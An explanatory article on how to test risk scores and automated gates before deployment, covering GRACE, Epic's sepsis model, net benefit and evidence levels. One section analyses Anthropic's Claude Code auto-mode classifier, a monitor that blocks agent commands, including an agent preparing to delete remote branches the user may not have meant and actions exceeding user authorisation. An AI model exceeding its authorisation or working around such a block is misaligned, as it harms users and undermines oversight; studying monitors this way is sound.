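# Testing risk scores and automated monitors that gate decisions before they are deployed

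## What it means for a score to gate a decision

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a stated bad event is for one case, such as a patient's death within six months or the loss of a user's files. Doctors have used such scores for decades, and software companies have more recently built comparable checks into AI agents, which are programs in which a language model issues commands on its own. A score gates a decision when a rule triggers, blocks or escalates an action once the score passes a set value, called the threshold. A case whose score crosses the threshold is called a flag. Developers mostly test how well the score predicts, but patients and users are affected by the gate, which can fail even when the score predicts well.

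### A clinical gate and an AI gate

Doctors compute the GRACE (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) score for patients with acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The score estimates a patient's risk of death in hospital and over the next six months. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* (Saito, Tateishi and colleagues, 2026) lists the score's eight inputs: age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, blood creatinine (a marker of kidney function), Killip class (a grading of heart failure), cardiac arrest, shifts in the ST segment of the electrocardiogram, and cardiac biomarkers.

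The gate applies to patients whose electrocardiogram lacks the persistent ST elevation that calls for immediate treatment. If such a patient scores above 140, guidelines steer the doctor towards coronary angiography within 24 hours. Angiography is an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries through a catheter that lets the team find and open a narrowed artery.

This is a fairly soft gate. In the United States, the *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) calls the 24-hour target "reasonable" for high-risk patients, a grade below a firm recommendation, and treats a score above 140 as one of several factors that favour early angiography. European cardiologists once gave their strongest grade to angiography within 24 hours for every patient in this group who tested positive for troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. They have since lowered the grade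 because the task force thought the stronger wording "couldn't be sustained", the cardiologist Robert Byrne told the medical news site MDedge.

The AI gate belongs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's machine. In its original setting, the agent asks the user before each such step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second language model, the classifier, replaces the user's approval. It checks commands that could do real damage and allows or blocks each one before it runs. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepared to delete branches on a remote server, which the user may not have intended. The classifier is meant to block such commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team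 plans now get this mode unless they change it.

A monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and may gate them. Anthropic's monitor returns a yes or a no, whereas GRACE returns a number. It still has a threshold, which Anthropic sets with a written instruction for the classifier's first pass to lean towards blocking.

### The five links from score to outcome

Five things have to happen before either gate does anybody any good:

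1. Someone or something computes the score.
2. Someone or something heeds it.
3. The decision changes from what it would otherwise have been.
4. Staff or software carry out the changed decision.
5. The action alters the outcome.

For a GRACE score to affect a decision, a clinician must have the eight values needed to calculate it, and a doctor must look at the result, say 152, and give it weight. The doctor must also do something different because of the score, a condition that is easy to overlook. If the cardiologist has already booked the patient for the next morning, a score of 152 doesn't change the decision, however accurate it is.

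Then the hospital has to perform the procedure in time. In the patient registry behind *Use, timing and outcome of coronary angiography*, only 60% of high-risk patients had angiography within 24 hours, and patients with a higher risk profile were less likely to have it early. We can't tell from this figure whether doctors chose to wait or hospitals had no slot. The fifth link is medical rather than organisational, because an early procedure helps only patients whom the wait would have harmed. GRACE estimates the risk of death, not how much of that risk a catheter can remove. For example, the score rises with age, which no procedure can change.

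In the AI gate, software joins the first two links by sending the verdict straight to the program that runs commands, so nobody can forget to look at it. The third link is still uncertain, because a block changes something only if the command would otherwise have run, and that depends on who was checking before. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Blocking a dangerous command makes a difference if the user would have clicked through the prompt, but a user who reads each prompt might have stopped the command anyway.

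The fourth link is also weaker than it looks, because the agent continues after its command is blocked. It receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block, so the outcome depends on its next command. The fifth link holds only if the branches mattered and no copy existed elsewhere, since otherwise blocking their deletion spares the user no loss.

### Gates that add an action and gates that withhold one

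A GRACE score above 140 leads to additional care, or at least earlier care. Other clinical gates are useful because they spare low-risk patients care. The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria (PERC) are eight items that let a doctor rule out a blood clot in the lung without a blood test or a scan if the patient is at very low risk. The HEART Pathway combines a five-part score for chest pain with two troponin measurements three hours apart to identify patients who can go home early. As Saito and colleagues explain, most people who come to an emergency department with chest pain do not have acute coronary syndrome, and evaluating them all fully is slow and expensive.

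The harm from an error depends on whether the gate adds or withholds an action. When a gate adds an action, a false flag exposes a patient to an unnecessary procedure, while a patient the score misses usually gets the same care as they would have without it. When a gate withholds an action, a patient wrongly scored as low risk loses a test or a bed that ordinary care would have provided. A gate that withholds an action therefore has to be shown to be safe before it is deployed.

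The Claude Code classifier withholds commands, but it can also add a human review, because the software stops the agent and calls in the user after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. What a gate adds or withholds also depends on what it replaces. The classifier only adds protection if the agent would otherwise run unchecked, but if it replaces a user who approves each step by hand, it withholds human review from every command it allows, much as the HEART Pathway withholds further tests from patients it sends home. Anthropic acknowledges that the mode using the classifier is a substantial improvement for people who had switched all prompts off, and arguably a step back for people who had been checking carefully.

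Gates also differ in how much they leave to a person. Some scores only inform the decision. HAS-BLED estimates the risk of major bleeding in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat for which doctors often prescribe blood thinners. Saito and colleagues say a high score should prompt the doctor to look for bleeding risks that treatment can reduce, not to rule out the drug. GRACE comes with a recommended action, which the doctor may decline. The classifier allows or denies each command on its own until the run of denials brings in the user. The more a score determines the decision, the less the second link can fail, and the more directly the score's errors lead to wrong actions.

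### The basic terms of accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will have the bad event. A score flags 80 of them, and also 180 of the 900 who will stay well.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with the event that the score flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of cases without the event that it leaves alone: 720 of 900, also 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 260, or 31%.

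All three depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the 100 but also flags more of the 900. The score itself doesn't determine where to set the threshold, and different bodies have set it differently. *Risk stratification in non-ST elevation acute coronary syndromes* reported in 2015 that European guidelines called for angiography within 24 hours for patients with a GRACE score above 140, while NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advised it within 96 hours for patients with a score of 88 or more.

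The figures also depend on which event the score is supposed to detect. GRACE estimates the risk of death, but *GRACE scores or high-sensitivity troponin for timing of coronary angiography* examines how well it detects heart attacks. The version of GRACE that estimates the combined risk of death or heart attack would find almost three times as many heart attacks as the version that estimates the risk of death at six months. Combining a GRACE score with a rapid troponin protocol raises sensitivity further but lowers the positive predictive value, so more patients without a heart attack face the risks of catheterization.

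Positive predictive value also depends on how often the event occurs, which matters a great deal for AI monitors. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls (the agent's requests to run a command or use a tool) and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Its specificity was therefore 99.6% and its sensitivity 83%. Suppose that one checked command in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 commands, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. If one command in 100 were dangerous, about two blocks in three would be correct.

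The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

A **process measure** records what people or software decided or did after the flag. One example is the share of patients who had early angiography, which was 60%. Another is in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, in which one team found a denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. These denials are evidence that the classifier blocks commands, and the story presents them as evidence that it does real work, but a count of denials cannot show how many of the blocked commands would have caused damage.

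An **outcome** is what finally happens to the patient, user or third party. If 30 of 1,000 patients die within six months, the outcome is a six-month mortality of 3%, regardless of what the staff did during that time.

**Non-inferiority** means that outcomes are not worse than the comparison by more than a margin fixed in advance. It is the natural standard for a gate that withholds care. Suppose 2% of patients come to harm under usual care, and investigators decide beforehand to tolerate an increase of at most one percentage point. If the trial's confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.5 to 0.9 points, the new pathway is non-inferior. If it runs from −1.0 to 1.4, the trial has not shown non-inferiority, even though it found no significant difference. A small trial can easily find no significant difference even when the new pathway is harmful.

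### Levels of evidence

Radiologists knew long before AI agents existed that an accurate scan may not benefit the patient. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts the evidence for a scan into six levels. Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next. The scheme applies to risk scores with little change, and the last column of the table matches each level to kinds of study used for scores and monitors.

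| Level | Question | Typical measure | Studies that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Does the tool give a reliable result? | Image resolution; for software, error rate and reproducibility | Bench tests |
| 2. Accuracy | Does the result separate cases with the event from cases without it? | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values | Validation studies; test sets for monitors; silent runs |
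| 3. Changed thinking | Does the result change the clinician's judgement? | Diagnosis before and after the test | Studies that record a judgement with and without the score |
| 4. Changed treatment | Does the patient's management change? | Process measures such as prescriptions or admissions | Audits; trials that count process measures |
| 5. Patient outcome | Is the patient better off? | Death, illness, quality of life | Impact trials that count outcomes |
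| 6. Social value | Is the benefit worth its cost to society? | Costs and benefits across a population | Economic evaluations |

A silent run, in which a score runs on live cases but nobody sees it or acts on it, cannot provide evidence above level 2 because the score has no chance to change anything. If the investigators also record what clinicians decided unaided, they can count the discordant cases, where the score and the clinician would choose differently. That count shows how many decisions the score could change at level 4, but not whether clinicians would change them. Net benefit calculations, which subtract false positives, weighted by their harm, from true positives, also rest on level 2 data and require a judgement about values. Models that combine level 2 data with known treatment effects can forecast level 5, but measuring it requires an impact trial, which compares outcomes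 with and without the score in use.

A trial's level depends on what it measures as well as on its design, so a large randomised trial that counts only admissions is at level 4. The scheme also doesn't cover all five links. If a doctor changes the plan, that counts at level 4 even if the hospital fails to carry out the new plan.

Level 3 mostly does not apply to a gate that decides by itself, because there is no clinician whose thinking has to change. The error rates Anthropic measured for its classifier are level 2 evidence, and the customer's count of denials is level 4 evidence. Level 5 would require counts of actual damage, such as lost data or leaked credentials, in comparable sessions with and without the classifier.

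Most evidence in medicine reaches only the lower levels of this ladder. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, observe that radiology research rarely gets beyond the first two levels, and that researchers often assume the benefit of treatment when they have measured only accuracy. They place the first possible benefit to the patient at level 5. They argue that a superb MRI scan for back pain that did not call for one is worth less than a poor head CT in a patient who may well be bleeding into the brain, because the CT is more likely to change treatment.

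Regulation explains part of the pattern. *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of tests for infectious diseases, reports that the trials manufacturers run for the US Food and Drug Administration often concentrate on levels 1 and 2, and that those data may not satisfy the insurers who decide whether to pay.

Researchers have since adapted the ladder to AI software. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* splits the first level in two, to separate software that works technically from software that could plausibly serve a clinical purpose. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because results from one hospital may not hold in another with different patients, staff and equipment.

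## Measuring whether a score is accurate and useful

Most of the evidence on risk scores is about accuracy, level 2 of the ladder. Researchers test a score first on the records they used to build it and later on patients from elsewhere. They usually report how well the score ranks patients and whether its predicted risks are right. A newer measure, net benefit, comes closer to showing whether a gate is worth having.

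### From development data to new hospitals

Developers build a score from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. A statistical method searches those records for the combination of measurements that best separates patients who had the event from patients who did not. Testing the score on the same records makes it look more accurate than it is, because the method also picks up patterns that arose by chance in those records. If four of the five patients with a rare blood group happened to die, the score will count that blood group as a risk factor. The problem gets worse when developers try many measurements and the records contain few events.

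Internal validation estimates how much of a score's apparent accuracy comes from chance patterns in the records used to build it. In cross-validation, developers split the records into, say, ten parts, build the score on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the records, rebuild the score in each, and measure how much worse each rebuilt score does on the full set than on its own sample. They then subtract the average drop from the original score's apparent accuracy.

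Neither method can show how the score will do in another hospital, because all the records reflect the same laboratories, patient mix and test-ordering habits. External validation applies the finished score, unchanged, to patients from other sites. A hospital that plans to use the score can do the same with its own past records, or with live cases in a silent run. Success at one new site doesn't guarantee success at the next, so no validation is final. Treatment can also distort validation data, because a patient whom doctors treat in time to prevent the event is recorded as not having had it.

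### Good ranking with wrong risks

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that have the event above cases that do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), which some papers call the C-statistic. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

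Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score gives each of 200 patients a risk of 20%, about 40 of them should have the event. Discrimination is how well a score separates patients who have the event from those who don't. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will have the event. A score sorts the patients into a higher-risk group of 300, with 80 events, and a lower-risk group of 700, with 20. The true risks are therefore about 27% and 3%. Doctors act when the predicted risk is 10% or more. The table shows three versions of the score that sort the patients identically but assign different risks to the two groups.

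| Version | Predicted risk, higher group | Predicted risk, lower group | AUC | Patients flagged | Events missed | Flags without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 27% | 3% | 0.78 | 300 | 20 | 220 |
| Risks too low | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.78 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Risks too high | 60% | 12% | 0.78 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 |

The AUC is the same in every row because it depends only on the order of the patients. But the gate works properly only in the first row. It never fires in the second and fires for everyone in the third. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes the same problem for a single patient. Dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten would not change the AUC, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

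Milder versions of this error occur in practice. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch primary care score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The developers also tested the score on 440 patients from a teaching hospital. Two forms of it ranked these patients well, with C-statistics of 0.80 and 0.84, but sepsis was 1.4 to 1.5 times as common as they predicted. A gate that used the uncorrected risks would have left some patients below the threshold who belonged above it. A hospital can often correct such errors by rescaling the risks on its own data, but rescaling can't fix a poor ranking.

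"Well calibrated" can also mean several things. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, set out four levels that earlier statisticians had defined:

- **Mean calibration** requires only that the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. A score that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would pass, although it tells nobody apart.
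- **Weak calibration** also requires that the risks are not systematically too extreme or too timid, which researchers check with a logistic regression.
- **Moderate calibration** requires predicted and observed risks to match at each level of predicted risk.
- **Strong calibration** requires a match for every combination of patient characteristics, which no realistic dataset is large enough to confirm.

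When a score gates a decision, its calibration matters most near the threshold. If doctors act when risk reaches 10%, mistaking a 60% risk for 80% doesn't change what they do, but mistaking a 6% risk for 14%, or the reverse, leads to the wrong decision.

The two measures can also favour different scores. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist choosing between them can't tell from those facts whether that model's better ranking of patients makes up for its inaccurate risk estimates.

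### Deriving net benefit from the threshold

Net benefit settles such choices by measuring what happens if doctors act on the flags. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006, and it can be derived by considering a single patient.

Let B be what a patient who would have the event gains from the action, and H what a patient who would not have it loses. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected value of acting is p × B − (1 − p) × H. Acting is worthwhile when this is positive, and the doctor is indifferent when it is zero. The risk at which that happens is the threshold, pt:

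pt × B = (1 − pt) × H, and therefore H/B = pt/(1 − pt)

Choosing a threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, and since nine of the ten biopsies would be needless, the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19 to 1, and one of 20% a ratio of 4 to 1. Counting the share of correct classifications treats both errors as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.

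Now suppose that doctors act on every flag in a group of n patients. The true positives (TP) each gain B and the false positives (FP) each lose H, so the total is TP × B − FP × H. Dividing by n and by B gives the standard formula:

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

The well-calibrated score from the table flags 300 of 1,000 patients at a threshold of 10%, and 80 of those flags are correct. Its net benefit is 80/1,000 − (220/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.080 − 0.024, or about 0.056. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so using the score is worth as much as finding about 56 of the 100 events with no false flags.

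To be useful, the score must have a higher net benefit than treating nobody or treating everybody. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 by definition. Treating everybody has a net benefit of 100/1,000 − (900/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), which is also 0 because the threshold here equals the overall event rate. At a lower threshold, it would be positive. The first miscalibrated version of the score flags nobody and the second flags everybody, so each has a net benefit of 0 despite its AUC of 0.78.

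Where treating everybody is normal practice, it is more natural to count the actions that a score avoids. Of every 1,000 patients, the score spares 700, of whom 680 did not need the action. The other 20 are missed events, each weighted as heavily as nine unnecessary actions. Subtracting 180 from 680 gives a net reduction of 500 unnecessary actions per 1,000 patients.

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that two percentages are enough to tell whether a score beats these policies. It beats treating nobody if the event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody if the event rate among unflagged patients is below it. In the example, the rates are 27% and 3%, on either side of the 10% threshold. A score that overestimates risk flags more low-risk patients, which lowers the event rate in the flagged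 group, possibly below the threshold. A score that underestimates risk leaves high-risk patients unflagged.

### How to read a decision curve

People disagree about harm ratios, so researchers calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds and plot it against the threshold as a decision curve. The plot has one line for each score, one for treating everybody and one for treating nobody. At any threshold, the highest line marks the best policy.

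Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of these men, 10% have an aggressive tumour. One option is a yes-or-no test with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures are enough to calculate the test's curve at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Missing a cancer is worse than a needless biopsy by | Biopsy everybody | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy nobody |
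|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 to 1 | 0.082 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | −0.125 | 0.018 | 0 |

A man who fears cancer enough to set his threshold at 5% is better off going straight to biopsy, because the test misses too many tumours. At 10% or 20%, the test is the better policy. By Hoessly's rule, the test is worth using only at thresholds between 6.9%, the share of men with a negative test who have an aggressive tumour, and 31%, the share among men with a positive test. Vickers and colleagues also consider a statistical model with an AUC of 0.79, which beats every alternative except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, the model avoids about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men compared with biopsying all of them.

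Researchers sometimes recommend a threshold from the part of the curve where their score does best. Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding, because the threshold has to be based on the harms of the two errors, which the curve doesn't show. They consider any threshold above 20% unreasonable for a prostate biopsy, so a score that does well only at 40% is of no use there. If the best policy changes within the range of reasonable thresholds, they would usually call the score's benefit unproven.

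Statisticians disagree about how much sampling uncertainty should affect a decision. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected value, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, because an observed net benefit varies from sample to sample. Vickers and colleagues have the better argument when a doctor must choose now between options that are equally easy to use. But the amount of uncertainty matters when a hospital would have to buy, install and maintain a gate, because the hospital can also wait for more data.

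If obtaining the score requires a risky or expensive procedure, the net benefit needs a separate adjustment. Researchers can ask how many patients they would be willing to put through the procedure to find one case if it were perfectly accurate. If the answer is 100, they subtract 1/100 from the net benefit, which would reduce the 0.056 in the example to 0.046.

### What the formula takes for granted

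Like the AUC, net benefit uses data only on predictions and events, so the threshold is the only part of the formula that reflects the action. Using it therefore means assuming that staff act on every flagged patient and no others, and that the action helps as much as the threshold implies.

In the 1,000-patient example, a researcher who had only the predictions and events would report a net benefit of 0.056, whether or not staff acted on the flags and whether or not the action helped. If staff act on a random half of the flags, the net benefit halves to 0.028. It would fall less if they mostly ignored false flags, and more if they mostly ignored correct ones. If they act on every flag but patients with the event gain only half the benefit assumed in setting the threshold, the first term shrinks from 0.080 to 0.040 while the harm from false positives stays at 0.024, leaving a net benefit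 of about 0.016. If the action does not help those patients at all, the net benefit is −0.024.

The threshold can be calculated from a known treatment effect. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The benefit equals the harm at a heart attack risk of 10%, because the drug then prevents a heart attack in 1% of patients. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. This calculation assumes the same relative effect in every patient. The formula also gives every true positive the same value, although some patients gain more from the action than others.

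The standard comparison also leaves out clinicians' judgement. It compares a score with treating everybody and treating nobody, but wards rarely do either, because clinicians already sort patients by judgement. A score with a net benefit of 0.056 adds nothing if unaided clinicians also achieve 0.056. Researchers can calculate the clinicians' net benefit with the same formula if somebody recorded their decisions.

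### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The score ran automatically and alerted staff to patients at risk. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but few outsiders had checked those figures.

Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients*, tested a sepsis risk score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the threshold they examined, the score flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The score flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of the 2,552 patients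 with sepsis. An alert could have made the most difference for these 183 patients.

Other hospitals found very different values. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled studies of five Epic models, including scores for readmission and missed appointments, and found lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

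Part of the explanation is that Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In 2022, Epic replaced that version with one that uses a different statistical method, predicts sepsis as clinically defined, and is adapted to each hospital's past patients before it goes live.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the new version, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems just after the switch, while the old version kept running silently on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare sites, they set each threshold so that the score caught 60% of sepsis cases.

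| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of flags that are right | False flags per right flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 4.0 |

The thresholds differ widely even though Epic had adapted the model to each system. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, its gate would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. The site with the highest AUC doesn't have the most reliable flags. The model ranks patients better at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so a larger share of its flags are false.

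Readers can use the last column to judge roughly whether a score is useful. By Hoessly's rule, flagging patients at Michigan is better than flagging nobody only if missing a case of sepsis is at least 6.7 times as bad as responding to a false flag. That seems plausible if the response is a nurse's visit, but much less plausible if it is a course of strong antibiotics.

These figures count each hospital stay once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and staff receive alerts around the clock. When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately, sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of the high scores. Staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced their number but did not make them more accurate.

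The reported sensitivity also leaves out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

When the model caught a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. That leaves time to act, but Wong and colleagues did not design the study to show whether patients did better, and they call for research on mortality. Epic says 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

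### Guidelines and rules

The main research guidelines and the rules for medical software in the United States and the European Union focus on honest reporting, sound methods and accuracy. They generally do not require developers to show that a risk score improves patient outcomes before hospitals use it.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the reporting standard for prediction studies. Its 27-item checklist covers what a study should disclose, including where the data came from, how missing values were handled, and how discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness were measured. It sets no minimum for any of them, so an article that fully reports a model with an AUC of only 0.55 still complies.

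PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study of a risk score is trustworthy. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied the tool, describes 34 questions, 16 on how developers built the model and 18 on how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants, the predictors, the outcome (the event that the score predicts, such as diabetes) and the analysis. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, which also applied the tool, rated an evaluation as having a high risk of bias if it failed in any one of these four areas. The tool doesn't assess what happens to patients when doctors use the score, so even a perfect rating means only that the accuracy figures are trustworthy.

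In the United States, the first legal question is whether the software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions a program must meet to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals, and it must work with ordinary medical information, support a professional's judgement without directing it, and let that professional review the basis of each recommendation. The agency doubts that anyone can do such a review under time pressure, when people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, so a sepsis alarm counts as a device.

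A score's time horizon can determine whether the FDA intends to enforce its device rules. In the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, officials compare two scores with the same inputs. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules if the score predicts future cardiovascular events in general and gives the one clinically appropriate recommendation, but it does if the score predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

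The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software provide accuracy data by describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the results of clinical validation studies, so that professionals can judge how it might perform in their own patients. This guidance does not cover what device makers must prove. Most devices enter the US market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which for a risk score usually means comparable accuracy. The FDA withdrew a separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

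The European Union comes closer to requiring evidence of outcomes. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires every manufacturer to carry out a clinical evaluation and show a clinical benefit, defined as a measurable, patient-relevant effect on health. But the definition also includes outcomes related to diagnosis and improvements in patient management, so a manufacturer can meet it by showing that the software detects the condition accurately. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, and into class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers of class III devices must run a clinical investigation, with some exceptions, but the regulation does not require them to compare patients treated with and without the software. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements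 on accuracy, robustness and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it does not require this comparison either.

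## Why an accurate score can leave outcomes unchanged

A score can rank patients as well as the updated Epic sepsis model does without changing death rates. It can help only the patients whose treatment it changes, and there may be few of them even when most of its flags are correct.

### The effect identity

Imagine the same hospital twice, once with a gate and once without it. Most patients get the same treatment both times, so they have the same outcome both times and add nothing to the difference. The whole effect comes from patients who get the treatment only because of the gate (group A, for added) and patients who miss it only because of the gate (group W, for withheld). Therefore:

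change in event rate = (share of patients in A × average change in their risk) + (share of patients in W × average change in their risk)

In symbols, Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, each equal to 1 if the bad event happens and 0 if it doesn't. P stands for a share of all patients and E for an average:

Δ = P(A) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A] + P(W) × E[Y(0) − Y(1) | W]

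The identity holds only if the gate affects outcomes solely by changing the action. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in analysing a Utah trial in which judges set bail with or without a risk score. The assumption is plausible there because the judges worked from paper files and defendants could not know whether the judge had seen a score. It is less safe on a hospital ward, where a patient who learns that she is at high risk may change her habits, and nurses who answer dozens of false alerts have less time for everybody else. An investigator would have to add such effects separately.

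### Losing the effect along the chain

The score in the 1,000-patient example flags 300 patients, including 80 of the 100 who have the event, and has a net benefit of 0.056. On a real ward, much less than that might reach the patients:

- Doctors are already treating 180 of the 300 flagged patients, which leaves 120.
- Staff follow the score in half of those, so 60 patients start treatment.
- These 60 have a risk of 20%, so 12 of them would have had the event.
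- The treatment prevents a quarter of events, so 3 of the 12 escape it.

The gate changes the action for 6% of patients and lowers their risk by 5 percentage points on average. The overall event rate therefore falls by 0.3 points (6% of 5), from 10.0% to 9.7%.

The process measure looks far better, because the share of flagged patients on treatment rises from 60% to 80%. This would look like a success in an audit of prescriptions, but a trial that counted events would need a very large number of patients to detect any difference.

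Of the 80 events in the flagged group, 24 occurred among the 120 untreated patients, a rate of 20%. The other 56 occurred among the 180 patients whom doctors were already treating, a rate of 31% even with treatment. Doctors had already identified many of the sickest patients, so the score's most obviously correct flags don't change treatment.

The next table changes one link at a time and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the 10% starting rate.

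| What is different | Patients whose treatment changes | Events averted | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 60 | 3 | 9.70% |
| A fifth of the 60 never get the treatment their doctor ordered | 48 | 2.4 | 9.76% |
| Staff follow every flag | 120 | 6 | 9.40% |
| Doctors were already treating only 60 of the 300 | 120 | 6 | 9.40% |
| The treatment prevents half of events | 60 | 6 | 9.40% |
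| The score is perfect | 22 | 5.5 | 9.45% |
| Staff follow every flag, doctors were treating only 60, and the treatment prevents half of events | 240 | 24 | 7.60% |

Because the effect is a product of several factors, doubling any one of them doubles the effect, and if any one is zero, there is no effect. Some factors can be changed more than others. A hospital can't make a drug twice as effective, but it may be able to get staff to respond to twice as many flags.

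The perfect score in the table, with an AUC of 1, would flag exactly the 100 patients who go on to have the event. Doctors are already treating 56 of them. If staff follow the score for half of the other 44, and treatment prevents the event in a quarter of those, it averts 5.5 events. The existing score would avert more than that if staff followed it every time.

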